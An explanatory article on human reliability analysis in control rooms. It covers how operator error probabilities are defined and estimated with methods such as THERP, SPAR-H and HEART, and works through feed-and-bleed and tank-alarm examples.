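# Human reliability analysis in control rooms: estimating the probability of operator error by judgement and from data

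## What human reliability analysis does and the terms it uses

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the practice of estimating how likely people are to fail at tasks that a plant's safety depends on. Analysts identify the tasks, work out how and under what conditions each could go wrong, and estimate the probability of each failure. These probabilities go into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines equipment and human failures to estimate how often accidents would happen. Outside the United States, PRA is often called probabilistic safety assessment. Most HRA methods are used in nuclear power, but *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) also lists uses in the oil industry, air traffic control and the automotive sector.

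*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course by Kelly and Boring (2009) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), puts the contribution of human error at 65 percent in commercial nuclear power and 80 to 90 percent in the chemical industry. Such shares depend heavily on how far back an investigator traces the causes of an accident. They also don't give the probability of error in any particular task, which a risk model needs.

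### The crew and the control room

A small crew runs a reactor from its control room. According to training slides from the NRC, a unit supervisor with a senior operator's licence directs the crew and gives the orders in an emergency. The operator at the controls watches the plant continuously, stays within the area of the reactor controls and makes routine adjustments to reactor power. The balance-of-plant operator carries out periodic tests and procedures and keeps the unit's written log. The shift described in the NRC's *Conduct of Operations* also includes a shift manager, a technical advisor and operators without a reactor licence, who typically work in the plant outside the control room.

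In normal running, operators mostly watch displays of pressures, temperatures, water levels and flows. An alarm sounds when a value leaves its permitted range, and the crew has written instructions for responding. In an emergency, the reactor usually shuts down automatically, many alarms may sound within seconds, and the crew turns to its emergency operating procedures, written steps that tell operators what to check and what to do depending on the reading. According to an unofficial wiki, samsinn-wikis' *Control-room Conduct of Operations*, the senior operator usually reads the steps aloud, the reactor operator performs them and calls out the readings, and the technical advisor separately monitors the critical safety functions. Each can therefore catch another's slips. Designers sometimes build the same division of work into the screens. Idaho National Laboratory, for example, drew up separate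 support displays for the reactor operator and the balance-of-plant operator, with different versions for normal running and for emergencies.

Operators still have much to work out when they follow written procedures. When the NRC studied crews in demanding simulated emergencies, it treated situation assessment (deciding what has happened to the plant) and response planning (deciding what to do about it) as part of their work, along with carrying out the procedure steps.

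One example is a crew that has lost all feedwater. In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, hot water from the core passes through steam generators, and feedwater pumps supply the generators with the water that carries the heat away. If every source of feedwater fails, the generators boil dry. The core still produces heat after shutdown, so the crew must either restore feedwater or cool the core directly. To cool it directly, they start high-pressure pumps that inject cold water and open a relief valve that lets hot water and steam out. Operators call this feed and bleed, and they have limited time to begin it.

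In a simpler case, a tank at a process plant is filling and a high-level alarm sounds. One operator has to notice the alarm, work out which tank it refers to and stop the flow before the tank overflows. The operator may have no colleague reading out steps, and the same alarm may have sounded many times before without consequence.

### Where the probability enters a risk model

A PRA starts from an initiating event, which disturbs normal operation and requires a successful response from equipment or people. Analysts then trace which further failures would turn the disturbance into an accident. The smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident is called a minimal cutset. A human failure is included in that combination alongside pump and valve failures and has its own probability.

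Suppose, with round numbers chosen for illustration, that a plant loses its main feedwater once in 100 years. The backup feedwater system fails on 1 in 100 of the occasions when the plant needs it, and the crew then fails to start feed and bleed in time on 1 in 100 occasions. The frequency of core damage by this route is

0.01 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

or one in a million per year. If the crew's failure probability is really 0.1, the result is one in 100,000 per year, ten times as high. Nothing else in the model has changed.

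The first number in the product is a frequency, expressed per unit of time. The other two are conditional probabilities, which have no units. The crew's 0.01 must be the chance of failure when main and backup feedwater have already been lost, with whatever alarms, confusion and time pressure that brings. An error rate from calm conditions cannot be used instead, even if it is for the same switches.

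An error in the estimated probability of an operator failure distorts a plant's estimated risk more when that failure accounts for a larger share of the total. *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* cites an earlier survey of risk assessments for pressurized-water reactors, in which failure to start feed and bleed contributed between 1 and 10 percent of the core damage frequency, with an average of 4 percent. In some assessments, a single human action was involved in as much as 40 percent. If a failure accounts for a share *s* of the estimated total and its true probability is *k* times the assumed one, the total changes by a factor of 1 − *s* + *ks*. Correcting a tenfold underestimate therefore multiplies the total by 1.36 when the share is 4 percent and by 4.6 when it is 40 percent.

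### Failures, errors and opportunities

In a risk model, a human failure event (HFE) is a failure by people to perform a defined safety function in a defined scenario. The term is narrower than "human error" in ordinary speech. In its 2013 glossary of risk terms, the NRC counts an error as a failure event only if nobody recovers it and it leaves a component, system or function failed or unavailable. An operator who reaches for the wrong switch, notices and corrects the mistake has made an error, but it does not count as a failure event. However, Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022) found in *The Human Failure event* that some methods apply the term to one failed task and others to the failure of a whole objective, such as cooling the core.

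The human error probability (HEP) is the probability that a task or human failure event goes wrong, per opportunity. An opportunity is one occasion on which the task had to be done. Where records exist, the simplest estimate is

HEP = number of errors ÷ number of opportunities.

If operators at the tank missed 3 of 600 high-level alarms, the estimated probability of missing an alarm is 0.005. The number of alarms matters because 3 misses out of 6 would give an estimate of 0.5. Boring gives a working range for error probabilities from 1 in 100,000 for highly reliable actions to 1 for certain failure, with skilled actions under ordinary conditions at about 0.001 to 0.01. Analysts call a value for ordinary conditions a nominal probability.

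Analysts then adjust the estimated probability of error for performance shaping factors (PSFs), the conditions that make error more or less likely. For control room work, the NRC's 2005 guide to good practice includes procedures, training, task complexity, workload, teamwork and the timing of the scenario. There is no agreed list, and Boring reports that methods use anywhere from one factor, usually the time available, to 50.

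An error of omission is a failure to take a required action, such as never starting feed and bleed. An error of commission is a wrong or unneeded action that makes matters worse. The standard example comes from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators shut off the water being injected into the reactor because they wrongly believed the system was full. Risk assessments have mostly modelled omissions, because procedures supply a finite list of required actions, while there is no obvious limit to the harmful things an operator might do. The NRC guide still recommends looking for important errors of commission, because the misleading conditions that produce them may be rare, but the error can be very likely once they arise.

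Analysts also distinguish failures by whether they occur before or after the initiating event. A failure before the event leaves equipment disabled without anyone knowing, as when a technician miscalibrates the tank's level sensor or leaves a valve shut after maintenance. Such work is familiar, usually done without stress and often checked afterwards. According to the NRC guide, the probability of failure should be roughly 0.0001 to 0.01 once those checks are counted. A failure after the event occurs during the response, when the crew has to diagnose the situation as well as act. The deliberately high values that analysts use for a first pass through the model reflect this difference. The guide sets a minimum of 0.01 for failures before the event and 0.1 for failures after it. Errors that cause the initiating event are seldom treated separately, because analysts usually include them in the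 event's frequency.

### From weapons assembly to reactors

Kelly and Boring trace the first HRA to Sandia, the American weapons laboratory, where staff studied human error in aircraft weapons systems in the 1950s. In 1962 Alan Swain, a psychologist at Sandia, presented an early version of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a meeting of the Human Factors Society. Boring calls it the first formal method for HRA. Through the 1960s Swain and colleagues gathered error data, mainly to support the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly. Assembly suits collecting such data because workers repeat the same steps, so both errors and opportunities for error accumulate.

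Swain next applied THERP to nuclear reactors. He discussed the idea with Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory in 1969, and by 1975 had used the method in the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of accident risk at nuclear plants. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 brought calls for regulation informed by risk assessment. Swain and Guttmann (1980) issued a draft handbook for interim use and comment. Sandia National Laboratories published the final version in 1983 as *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which gave analysts methods, models and estimated error probabilities. Boring describes every later method as either a refinement of THERP or an attempt to fix its perceived shortcomings, and cites a 2009 review that counted 39 distinct methods.

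### Why judgement filled the gap

Accidents provide far less data on human error than assembly lines do. Between 1990 and 1992 the NRC studied 17 events at American reactors. It judged these to be a quarter to a third of the events that had significantly challenged operating crews over two and a half years. That implies about 50 to 70 such events nationwide, spread over different plants, faults and crews, so hardly any would have been opportunities for the same failure event.

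Small error probabilities are hard to establish from data because they require many trials. If crews perform a task *N* times without an error, and the trials are independent and comparable, an analyst can say with 95 percent confidence only that the error probability is below about 3/*N*. Showing that it is below 0.01 takes about 300 faultless trials, and showing that it is below 0.001 takes about 3,000. A plant with six crews, each rehearsing the loss of all feedwater once a year, would need 50 years to complete 300 trials.

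Experimental psychology did not supply the missing numbers either. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, mostly ran experiments to improve particular designs, and measured things such as workload that do not convert readily into error probabilities. Julius Persensky, who led human factors research at the NRC, said HRA was partly to blame because its practitioners had never specified which values they needed and under what conditions. *Task HF7* records the NRC's plans from 1986 for a human reliability data bank. Decades later, in remarks to Boring, Swain called the failure to develop more hard data "a disappointment to me" and said that he had never regarded the tables in THERP as final.

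So analysts took an error probability measured or estimated for one task, judged how closely another task resembled it, and adjusted the probability to fit. When the tables listed no similar task, they asked people who knew the work to estimate the probability.

### Four sources of numbers

Judgement remains the main source of error probabilities. A judged probability is one that specialists set, either in a formal elicitation or by adapting a reference table. It is often based indirectly on evidence. For example, the NRC has searched the research literature for error data to support its newer methods, but then had to generalise the findings to the tasks in those methods.

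Simulator records come from crews performing scenarios in a training or research simulator. They contain both errors and opportunities for error, and an instructor can stage an accident that no crew has faced in real operation. Paglioni and colleagues cite two large collections, the NRC's SACADA and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's HuREX, which record performance by task or by similar small units of crew work. Researchers can also use simulators to check analysts' predictions. In experiments at Halden in Norway, 14 crews worked through scenarios that included a loss of feedwater so that researchers could compare the outcome with what analysts had predicted.

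Event reports are accounts of incidents written afterwards for a company or regulator. Hallbert, Chang and colleagues (2007), in *Human Event Repository and Analysis (HERA)*, set out a scheme for coding human performance information from nuclear plants in a common form. Event reports describe real failures in detail, but they do not normally count the times other operators did the same task correctly.

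Operational logs are the alarm and event journals, records of control actions, and shift notes made during normal running. An analyst can in principle count both errors and opportunities for error from a journal that records each high-level alarm and each valve movement, provided the analyst can tell from it what the operator should have done. Practices for recording errors are still developing. A Chinese draft standard, CESS (2026), would give nuclear plants one systematic way to record and analyse human errors from both plant operation and simulator training.

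*Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (2018), the presentation that described the Halden experiments, asked, "Can data replace HRA methods?" The answer may differ from one failure to another. A busy process plant may log hundreds of high-level alarms in a year, each with a response that an analyst can check. A statistical model can use such records of opportunities and errors to estimate an error probability, which is then called a fitted probability. Total losses of feedwater are too rare for any plant to log hundreds of them, so a fitted probability for a crew's response to one would have to come from simulators or from other tasks that someone has judged similar enough.

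## Defining the failure and the conditions that shape it

Before estimating the probability of a failure, an analyst has to define what counts as failure, what the operators must do to succeed, and the conditions they work under. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, give the classic order of work. The analyst visits the plant, collects information from the systems analysts who model the equipment, talks or walks through the task with operators, breaks it into steps, and only then assigns probabilities. Bell and Swain call the process highly iterative because findings at a later stage often change an earlier one.

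### The function, the success criterion and the time limit

The analysis starts from a safety function, such as removing heat from the reactor core after a total loss of feedwater. Under Bell and Swain's procedure, the systems analysts decide what counts as success, and the human reliability analysts then work out which errors would prevent it. The reactor crew succeeds if it has the injection pumps running and the relief valve open in time to protect the core. At the process plant, a board operator, who runs the plant from control room screens, succeeds by stopping the transfer into the tank before it overflows.

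Neither criterion can be used until it has a time limit. If the failure is defined as "the crew does not start feed and bleed", a crew that starts it after the core is damaged counts as having succeeded. Without a time limit, two people could also watch the same simulator recording and disagree about whether the crew failed. The NRC's 2005 guide, *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, avoids this by defining the failure as not starting feed and bleed within 5 minutes after reactor pressure reaches 2,400 pounds per square inch. Everyone can then time the crew from the same pressure reading.

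Engineers calculate the time available from the plant's physical behaviour, while the time required depends on the crew. If a crew has 45 minutes from the loss of feedwater and the median time required is 25 minutes, the margin is 20 minutes. That margin is not enough to calculate the probability that a crew runs out of time, because the probability also depends on how much crews vary. With the same median, 1 crew in 20 might need more than 45 minutes, or only 1 in 1,000.

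Both times are measured from the loss of feedwater, but the crew cannot respond until it receives a cue. If the water in the steam generators takes 15 minutes to fall to the level at which the procedure calls for feed and bleed, the crew has 30 of the 45 minutes left. A typical crew takes 10 minutes to diagnose and act, so the margin is 20 minutes. An analyst who compared those 10 minutes with the full 45 would put the margin at 35 minutes.

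The time available depends on the space left in the tank and the flow into it. Suppose 60 cubic metres remain above the alarm level and liquid enters at 240 cubic metres per hour. The tank overflows after 60 ÷ 240 hours, or 15 minutes. If the inlet valve takes 2 minutes to close, the operator must act within 13 minutes of the alarm. At twice the flow, the limit is 5.5 minutes, so the same alarm can involve two different failure events. For similar reasons, the NRC guide advises against borrowing times from another plant without justification.

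### Cues and procedure steps

A cue is a signal that action is needed, such as an alarm, a reading or a call from a colleague. The analyst lists the cues, notes when each appears, and finds the procedure step that links each one to an action. In the Halden loss-of-feedwater scenario, crews were to start feed and bleed when the water level fell below 12 percent in two of the three steam generators, or when reactor pressure rose because the generators were no longer removing heat. The tank operator's cues are the alarm, the level on the screen, and perhaps a running total of the quantity transferred.

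A failed sensor can hide several cues at once. If a tank's alarm and screen both take their level from one gauge and the gauge sticks, the operator sees a steady level and hears no alarm. A failure event defined as "no action within 13 minutes of the alarm" doesn't cover this case. The case needs its own event, in which the only cue may be that the quantity pumped no longer matches the level shown. Analysts can find such cases by tracing each cue back to its instrument. The Halden researchers made a similar distinction in a scenario where crews had to isolate a relief valve that had stuck partly open. The indicator showed the valve open for half the crews and closed for the other half, and the researchers defined a separate failure event for each group.

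Procedures can also fit the situation badly. Under the NRC guide, analysts should look for accident conditions in which a procedure contains an ambiguous decision point or incorrect guidance. Suppose the crew's procedure is to try restoring feedwater first, and a pump starts but delivers too little water. The crew could reasonably keep working on the pump while the steam generators continue to empty. An analyst may first suspect such a mismatch when operators answer a question about a written step with "it depends".

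### Breaking down the task and walking it through

In a hierarchical task analysis, the analyst starts with a goal, divides it into sub-tasks, and divides those again where necessary. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020) gives the example of an operator manually starting blowdown, the emergency release of pressure from a plant. The first three of the four sub-tasks are mainly mental and the last is mainly physical, so a breakdown that recorded only switches and valves would miss most of the task.

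For the tank alarm, a first breakdown might look like this:

| Sub-task | Cue | Possible error | Condition to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | Sound and alarm list | Misses it among other alarms | Number of alarms, other work |
| Identify the tank and the transfer | Tank number, level display | Picks the wrong tank | Similar numbering, screen layout |
| Decide to stop the transfer | Level trend, alarm instructions | Waits, expecting a false alarm | History of false alarms |
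| Stop the flow | Pump and valve controls | Closes the wrong valve, or acts too late | Layout of controls, time left |
| Confirm that the flow has stopped | Flow and level readings | Omits the check | Interruptions, speed of the display |

The analyst then checks the task breakdown with the people who do the work, because written procedures may not describe how they actually do it. The Energy Institute reports that some practitioners would rather have an operator walk through the task and explain it than watch it being done, because they can ask questions without interrupting at a critical moment. Operators may be reluctant to admit that they depart from the rules, so the institute suggests agreeing on confidentiality beforehand. It also recommends including less experienced staff, who are less likely to share the assumptions of experienced operators.

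In a nuclear plant, analysts can also watch crews in the simulator. According to the NRC guide, they may find that a "single action" in a procedure involves many switches operated in a particular order, or hear operators say they would hesitate to restart the reactor coolant pumps, even though the procedure directs them to, because their training has taught them about the possible harm. Either discovery can change the time required or add a new error to the analysis.

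### Identifying errors and rating the conditions

Analysts can search for possible errors systematically by applying a list of prompts to each sub-task. The Energy Institute list includes an action done too late, the right action on the wrong object, an omitted check and information wrongly interpreted. Applying every prompt to every sub-task usually takes too much effort, so the session leader selects the ones that matter. For each error, the group also records its consequences and any existing chance of recovery.

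The NRC guide requires analysts to consider both diagnosis and execution. A crew may fail to realise that it needs feed and bleed, or may realise this but fail to open the valve. Bell and Swain exclude sabotage but not deliberate shortcuts, because an employee may depart from a procedure believing that another way is safer or more efficient.

Next, the analyst rates the performance shaping factors, using what they learned about this task at this plant from the walk-through. For work outside the control room, the NRC guide adds factors such as access to the equipment, special tools, communication and physical fitness. It leaves out the wider influence of the organisation, on the ground that methods for including it were still being researched.

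Factors often overlap. If the crew has little time, an analyst might rate time as poor and, for that same reason, rate stress and workload as high. All three ratings then rest on one fact, and a method that applies a multiplier for each will count it three times. The analyst can detect the overlap by writing down the evidence for each rating and checking for repetition. A separate rating for stress is justified only if something besides the lack of time contributes to it, such as the prospect of releasing radioactive water into the containment building.

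### How finely to divide a task

A task analysis has no natural stopping point. "Start feed and bleed" can be one task, two (start the pumps, open the valve) or several dozen individual readings and switch movements. The level of detail can raise or lower the estimated error probability. Suppose all ten steps of a task must go right and each has an independent error probability of 0.003. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 0.03, ten times what an analyst would get by treating the whole task as one such step. Now suppose an error goes undetected only if an operator misses three checks in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. Multiplying these gives 0.001, but if an operator who misses the first check is certain to miss the others, the probability is still 0.1.

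The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran into this problem in the 1980s, when it organised a benchmark exercise to compare HRA methods. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part, as reported by Poucet (1988), in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*. They analysed work on the feedwater systems of a German pressurized-water reactor, including routine tests and maintenance. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, describe the three rounds that the routine work required:

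- In the first round, the teams had the same documents, including the procedures and a video of the task, but used their own methods. They divided the work differently or concentrated on different parts of it, which made their results virtually impossible to compare.
- For the second, the organisers fixed the assumptions and limited the analysis to two failures: not detecting a faulty check valve, and leaving venting valves open after a test. The probabilities still varied widely, partly because teams continued to differ over how far to divide the task and how to treat recovery.
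- In the third, the organisers supplied the whole analysis of one failure except the numbers. The spread narrowed, although considerable differences remained.

The exercise did not measure how often real operators failed, so it could not establish which team was closest to the truth. It did show that much of the disagreement arose before anyone chose a probability. According to Boring and colleagues, the teams that divided tasks most finely tended to overlook the most important errors. Boring and Joe (2014), in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis*, add that finer division produced lower probabilities, which they consider unrealistic because the teams had not properly accounted for links between errors.

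Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events* that the standard American definition of a human failure event still does not specify how many tasks such an event contains, and that some newer methods give less guidance on this than THERP did. The Halden study avoided this problem by defining its failures closely, arguably more closely than an ordinary risk assessment would. This made it easier to compare analysts' predictions with what the crews did, but the results reveal less about how well analysts define failures for themselves.

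The NRC guide lets analysts combine actions into one failure event if the actions have related effects, the same factors influence them, and combining them does not conceal a link with an error elsewhere in the model. Starting the injection pumps and opening the relief valve from the same control room, minutes apart, will often meet these conditions. If someone had to open a valve by hand in a steam-filled room, that action would need its own event. Analysts at process plants face a similar choice when they name a task. The Energy Institute considers "open valve" too narrow, because it omits finding the right tank and checking its level, and "draining operation" too wide to analyse. It considers "draining an LPG (liquefied petroleum gas) tank" about right.

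### Good practice in nuclear and process plants

The NRC guide supports the agency's reviews of risk assessments but does not set legal requirements, and the NRC does not expect every analysis to follow every practice in it. A deliberately pessimistic analysis may be enough if the plant's estimated risk remains acceptable. For a realistic analysis, the guide calls for a team that includes risk modellers, human factors specialists, engineers who calculate temperatures and pressures, and people from operations, training and maintenance. It discourages the older practice of giving a specialist a finished list of failures and having them fill in the probabilities. Analysts should not normally count on heroic actions, such as entering an area of extreme radiation, or on actions without a procedure or training behind them. They should document their work well enough for a knowledgeable reviewer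 to reproduce it approximately.

Process plants more often use safety-critical task analysis, which examines tasks where human performance could cause a major accident or fail to limit one. The site identifies its major hazards, ranks tasks by the consequences of failure and the degree of human involvement, and studies the most critical in detail. The Government of Western Australia, as regulator, sets out much the same steps in *Human factors for major hazard facility, petroleum, and geothermal energy operations*. According to the Health and Safety Executive's presentation *Analysing the human contribution to risk in the UK offshore industry*, offshore operators in Britain have a legal duty to identify human errors that could contribute to a major accident and to show that they have reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

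Nuclear and petroleum analysts tend to find different errors. Boring and Joe describe nuclear practice as top-down, meaning that analysts start with equipment that could fail and ask how people might contribute. In the petroleum industry, they more often start with the task and ask which errors could matter. The top-down approach readily finds omitted procedure steps but can miss errors of commission and mistakes made long before an accident, in design or maintenance. Boring and Joe cite a review of nuclear operating events in which these earlier errors appeared four times as often as errors with an immediate effect. Starting from the task can also leave gaps, and the Energy Institute warns that sites often overlook maintenance and testing, partly because many such tasks have no written procedure.

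A nuclear analysis has to supply a probability to the risk model, whereas safety-critical task analysis usually ends with a list of improvements. The Energy Institute advises care in deciding when to quantify human failure, because the work takes effort, relevant data are scarce and rule-breaking is difficult to account for. It suggests first asking whether the site can remove the hazard or the need for human action. At the tank, a separate level switch could stop the pump automatically, although someone would have to maintain and test the switch.

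A site that later wants an error rate for its tank alarms will need definitions that this kind of analysis may not have supplied. It must set the time limit for responding and decide which alarms count as opportunities for error. For example, an alarm that sounds after the operator has stopped the transfer should not count.

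## Calculating an error probability from tables and multipliers

Once analysts have defined a failure, they usually look up the probability of error for a similar task and adjust it for the conditions. THERP, SPAR-H, HEART and IDHEAS-ECA all work this way, but they differ in how finely they divide the task, how they combine the adjustments and where their numbers came from.

The crew that has lost all feedwater is a useful test case for three of them. It has 30 minutes left when the water in the steam generators falls to the level at which the procedure calls for feed and bleed. If starting the injection pumps and opening the relief valve takes 5 minutes, the crew has 25 minutes to recognise the need and decide to act.

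### THERP: one error at a time

In THERP, the analyst draws the task as an event tree. Each possible error is a fork, with success on the left and failure on the right, and the forks follow the order of the work. The probability at each fork is conditional on what happened at the forks above it. At first the analyst follows only the path on which everything goes right, because one error is enough to fail the task, and leaves recovery until later. If the errors along that path have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

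P(failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Bell and Swain worked through such a tree for a small leak of reactor coolant, taking their probabilities from the THERP handbook. The same table entries can be applied to feed and bleed:

| Possible error | Table value | Error factor | Doubled for stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the procedure step | 0.01 | 3 | 0.02 |
| Selects the wrong pump switch from a clearly marked group | 0.001 | 3 | 0.002 |
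| Selects the wrong valve switch from several that look alike | 0.003 | 3 | 0.006 |
| Turns the valve switch the wrong way | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.0002 |

The omission value applies to a procedure with more than ten steps and no boxes to tick. Multiplying the four probabilities of success gives 0.972, so the probability of at least one error is 0.028.

The error factor expresses the uncertainty in a table value. Each value is the median of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail towards high values. Dividing the median by the error factor gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying by it gives the 95th. An entry of 0.01 with an error factor of 3 therefore covers a range from about 0.003 to 0.03. The mean is higher than the median, by a factor of 1.25 when the error factor is 3 and 2.7 when it is 10. An analyst who puts medians into a risk model designed for means will understate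 the risk.

Bell and Swain doubled the table values for single, well-defined actions because operators following an emergency procedure are under moderately high stress. They multiplied the values by 5 for "dynamic" tasks, which involve continuous monitoring or decisions. In their example, the operators had to read a graph of pressure against temperature, and the multiplier raised the chance of misreading it from 0.01 to 0.05. Even after they allowed for a second operator who might catch the error, misreading the graph accounted for almost a third of the total failure probability of 0.08 in the control room.

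The handbook has a higher category, threat stress, which multiplies the values for single actions by 5. In a training exercise about coolant leaking outside the containment building, Kelly and Boring assign threat stress to every subtask because the crew has just received a high-radiation alarm. If an analyst judged feed and bleed to be equally frightening, the error probability would rise from 0.028 to about 0.07.

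These values assume that the crew knows what to do. For diagnosis, THERP has a separate curve that gives the probability that the whole crew has still not diagnosed the event a given time after a compelling signal. On the nominal curve, the probability is 1 after 1 minute, 0.1 after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20, 0.001 after 30 and 0.0001 after 60. At 25 minutes it is about 0.003. Combining this with the action errors gives

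1 − (0.997 × 0.972) = 0.031.

Because the curve is steep, errors in timing change the estimate substantially. An analyst who counted time from the loss of feedwater, 15 minutes before the cue, would allow 40 minutes for diagnosis instead of 25 and get about 0.0004. Training has an even larger effect, because analysts use the lower bound of the curve for a well-known event that crews practise regularly in the simulator, and the upper bound for one they have not practised. With an error factor of 10, the diagnosis probability at 25 minutes could range from 0.0003 to 0.03.

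### Where the THERP values came from

Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, described the values as generic error probabilities and the handbook as an expansion of the error analyses in the Reactor Safety Study. The 1980 draft from Sandia National Laboratories lists the evidence for these probabilities: nuclear plants and their simulators, process industries, industrial and military records, field studies, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. For extreme stress, Swain and Guttmann drew on Ronan's study of bomber crews in emergencies and on Berkun's experiments, which led army recruits to believe they were in danger. The diagnosis curve is based on expert judgement because no one had data from enough real accidents to calculate how many crews were still undecided after 30 minutes.

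A table value can look more like a measurement than it is. Analysts have to judge how closely their task matches the one in the table. Bell and Swain had no information on how easily operators could find certain switches in a ventilation room, so they assumed the switches were hard to tell apart and used an error probability of 0.003. They advised analysts to record the table, the item and the reason for every change, partly because many entries have the same value and a reviewer could not otherwise tell which one the analyst had used.

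Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their probabilities should be adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and working practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. THERP suits such comparisons well. For example, if the plant adds tick boxes to the feed-and-bleed procedure and operators use them, the table value for omitting a step falls from 0.01 to 0.003, and the estimate for the whole event falls from 0.031 to about 0.017. However, the method is laborious, and its tables cover paper procedures, analogue meters and alarm tiles. An analyst studying a control room where operators open valves by clicking on a screen has to decide whether a mistaken click is like selecting the wrong switch.

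### SPAR-H: two starting values and eight factors

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) is much quicker. Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the NRC, whose analysts use it to assess events and plant conditions. The analyst divides the failure into diagnosis, with a nominal probability of 0.01, and action, with a nominal probability of 0.001, instead of searching for individual slips. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking involved, including a simple decision to act. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) recommends including both parts unless there is a specific reason to leave one out.

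The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors. For diagnosis, the worksheets that Kelly and Boring reproduce have these multipliers:

| Factor | Adverse conditions | Favourable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate ×10 | Extra ×0.1; expansive ×0.01 |
| Stress | High ×2; extreme ×5 | None |
| Complexity | Moderate ×2; high ×5 | Obvious diagnosis ×0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low ×10 | High ×0.5 |
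| Procedures | Poor ×5; incomplete ×20; unavailable ×50 | Diagnostic ×0.5 |
| Displays and controls | Poor ×10; missing or misleading ×50 | Good ×0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded ×5 | None |
| Work processes | Poor ×2 | Good ×0.8 |

The method treats failure as certain if time is inadequate or the operator is unfit. The multipliers for action are mostly the same as those for diagnosis, but the multiplier for low experience is lower (×3) and the one for poor work processes is higher (×5).

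Suppose the analyst rates stress as high, because feed and bleed will release radioactive water inside the containment building, and complexity as moderate, because the crew is still trying to restore feedwater. The calculation is then

- diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04
- action: 0.001 × 2 × 2 = 0.004
- total: 0.04 + 0.004 = 0.044.

The crew has 25 minutes for diagnosis, and credit for extra time requires more than 30, so time does not change the result here. A crew with 31 minutes might qualify for the ×0.1 multiplier, which would reduce the diagnosis probability from 0.04 to 0.004. Human thinking does not change so abruptly at 30 minutes, and Whaley and colleagues warn analysts against relying on very precise time estimates near the threshold.

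The SPAR-H result of 0.044 is close to the THERP result of 0.031, but different errors account for most of each total. Diagnosis contributes nine-tenths of the total in SPAR-H and about one-tenth in THERP, where omitting a procedure step contributes most. A manager who saw only the SPAR-H analysis might spend money on training crews to recognise when they need feed and bleed, while one who saw only the THERP analysis might add tick boxes to the procedure.

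Now suppose the procedure is ambiguous about when to stop trying to restore feedwater. Rating procedures as poor multiplies the diagnosis probability by 5. The combined multiplier is 2 × 2 × 5 = 20, which would give 0.2. When three or more factors are adverse, though, SPAR-H analysts have to use a correction:

HEP = (nominal × multiplier) ÷ [nominal × (multiplier − 1) + 1]

= (0.01 × 20) ÷ (0.01 × 19 + 1) = 0.17.

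The correction multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the result cannot exceed 1, however large the multiplier. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 99, or 20 failures in 119 attempts, which is a probability of 0.17. Adding the unchanged action probability still gives a total of about 0.17, almost four times the estimate with an adequate procedure.

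According to Whaley and colleagues, the nominal error probability of 0.001 for action comes from error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial. The method's developers also drew on THERP for many of the multipliers, so agreement between the two methods does not independently confirm either. Whaley and colleagues reserve the favourable rating for procedures that clearly speed up a difficult diagnosis. An analyst might otherwise give it automatically to modern emergency procedures, because they mostly direct crews by symptoms, such as falling pressure. Whaley and colleagues describe this rating as reducing the error probability tenfold, but on the worksheets it only halves it.

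SPAR-H suits a reviewer who needs an estimate soon after an event and already has a defined failure to assess. It gives no guidance on finding failures. Petro-HRA, a Norwegian adaptation for the petroleum industry, adds that guidance, with instructions for defining scenarios and analysing tasks before estimating probabilities. It also revises SPAR-H's factors and replaces its two starting values with a single nominal probability of 0.01, because diagnosis and action are hard to separate in practice.

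### HEART and the tank alarm

A process plant may have neither a PRA nor a specialist to build a THERP tree. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jeremy Williams proposed in 1985, needs neither. The analyst picks the closest of nine generic task types, each with a nominal error probability, and then chooses from 38 error-producing conditions, which are HEART's version of performance shaping factors. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, *M*. The analyst judges what proportion of the maximum effect, *A*, applies to the task and calculates

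HEP = nominal × [(*M*₁ − 1) × *A*₁ + 1] × [(*M*₂ − 1) × *A*₂ + 1] × …

If a condition is absent, *A* is 0 and its bracket equals 1. If the condition is as bad as it can be, *A* is 1 and the bracket equals *M*.

For the high-level tank alarm, the closest task type is changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking. Its nominal probability is 0.003. Two conditions make matters worse. The operator has 13 minutes to respond, with limited time to notice and correct a mistake, and the alarm has to compete with many others. HEART's maximum multipliers are 11 for a shortage of time and 10 for a low signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that the important signal is hard to pick out. If the analyst judges that 20 percent of the time effect and 30 percent of the signal effect apply,

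HEP = 0.003 × [(11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1] × [(10 − 1) × 0.3 + 1]

= 0.003 × 3 × 3.7 = 0.033.

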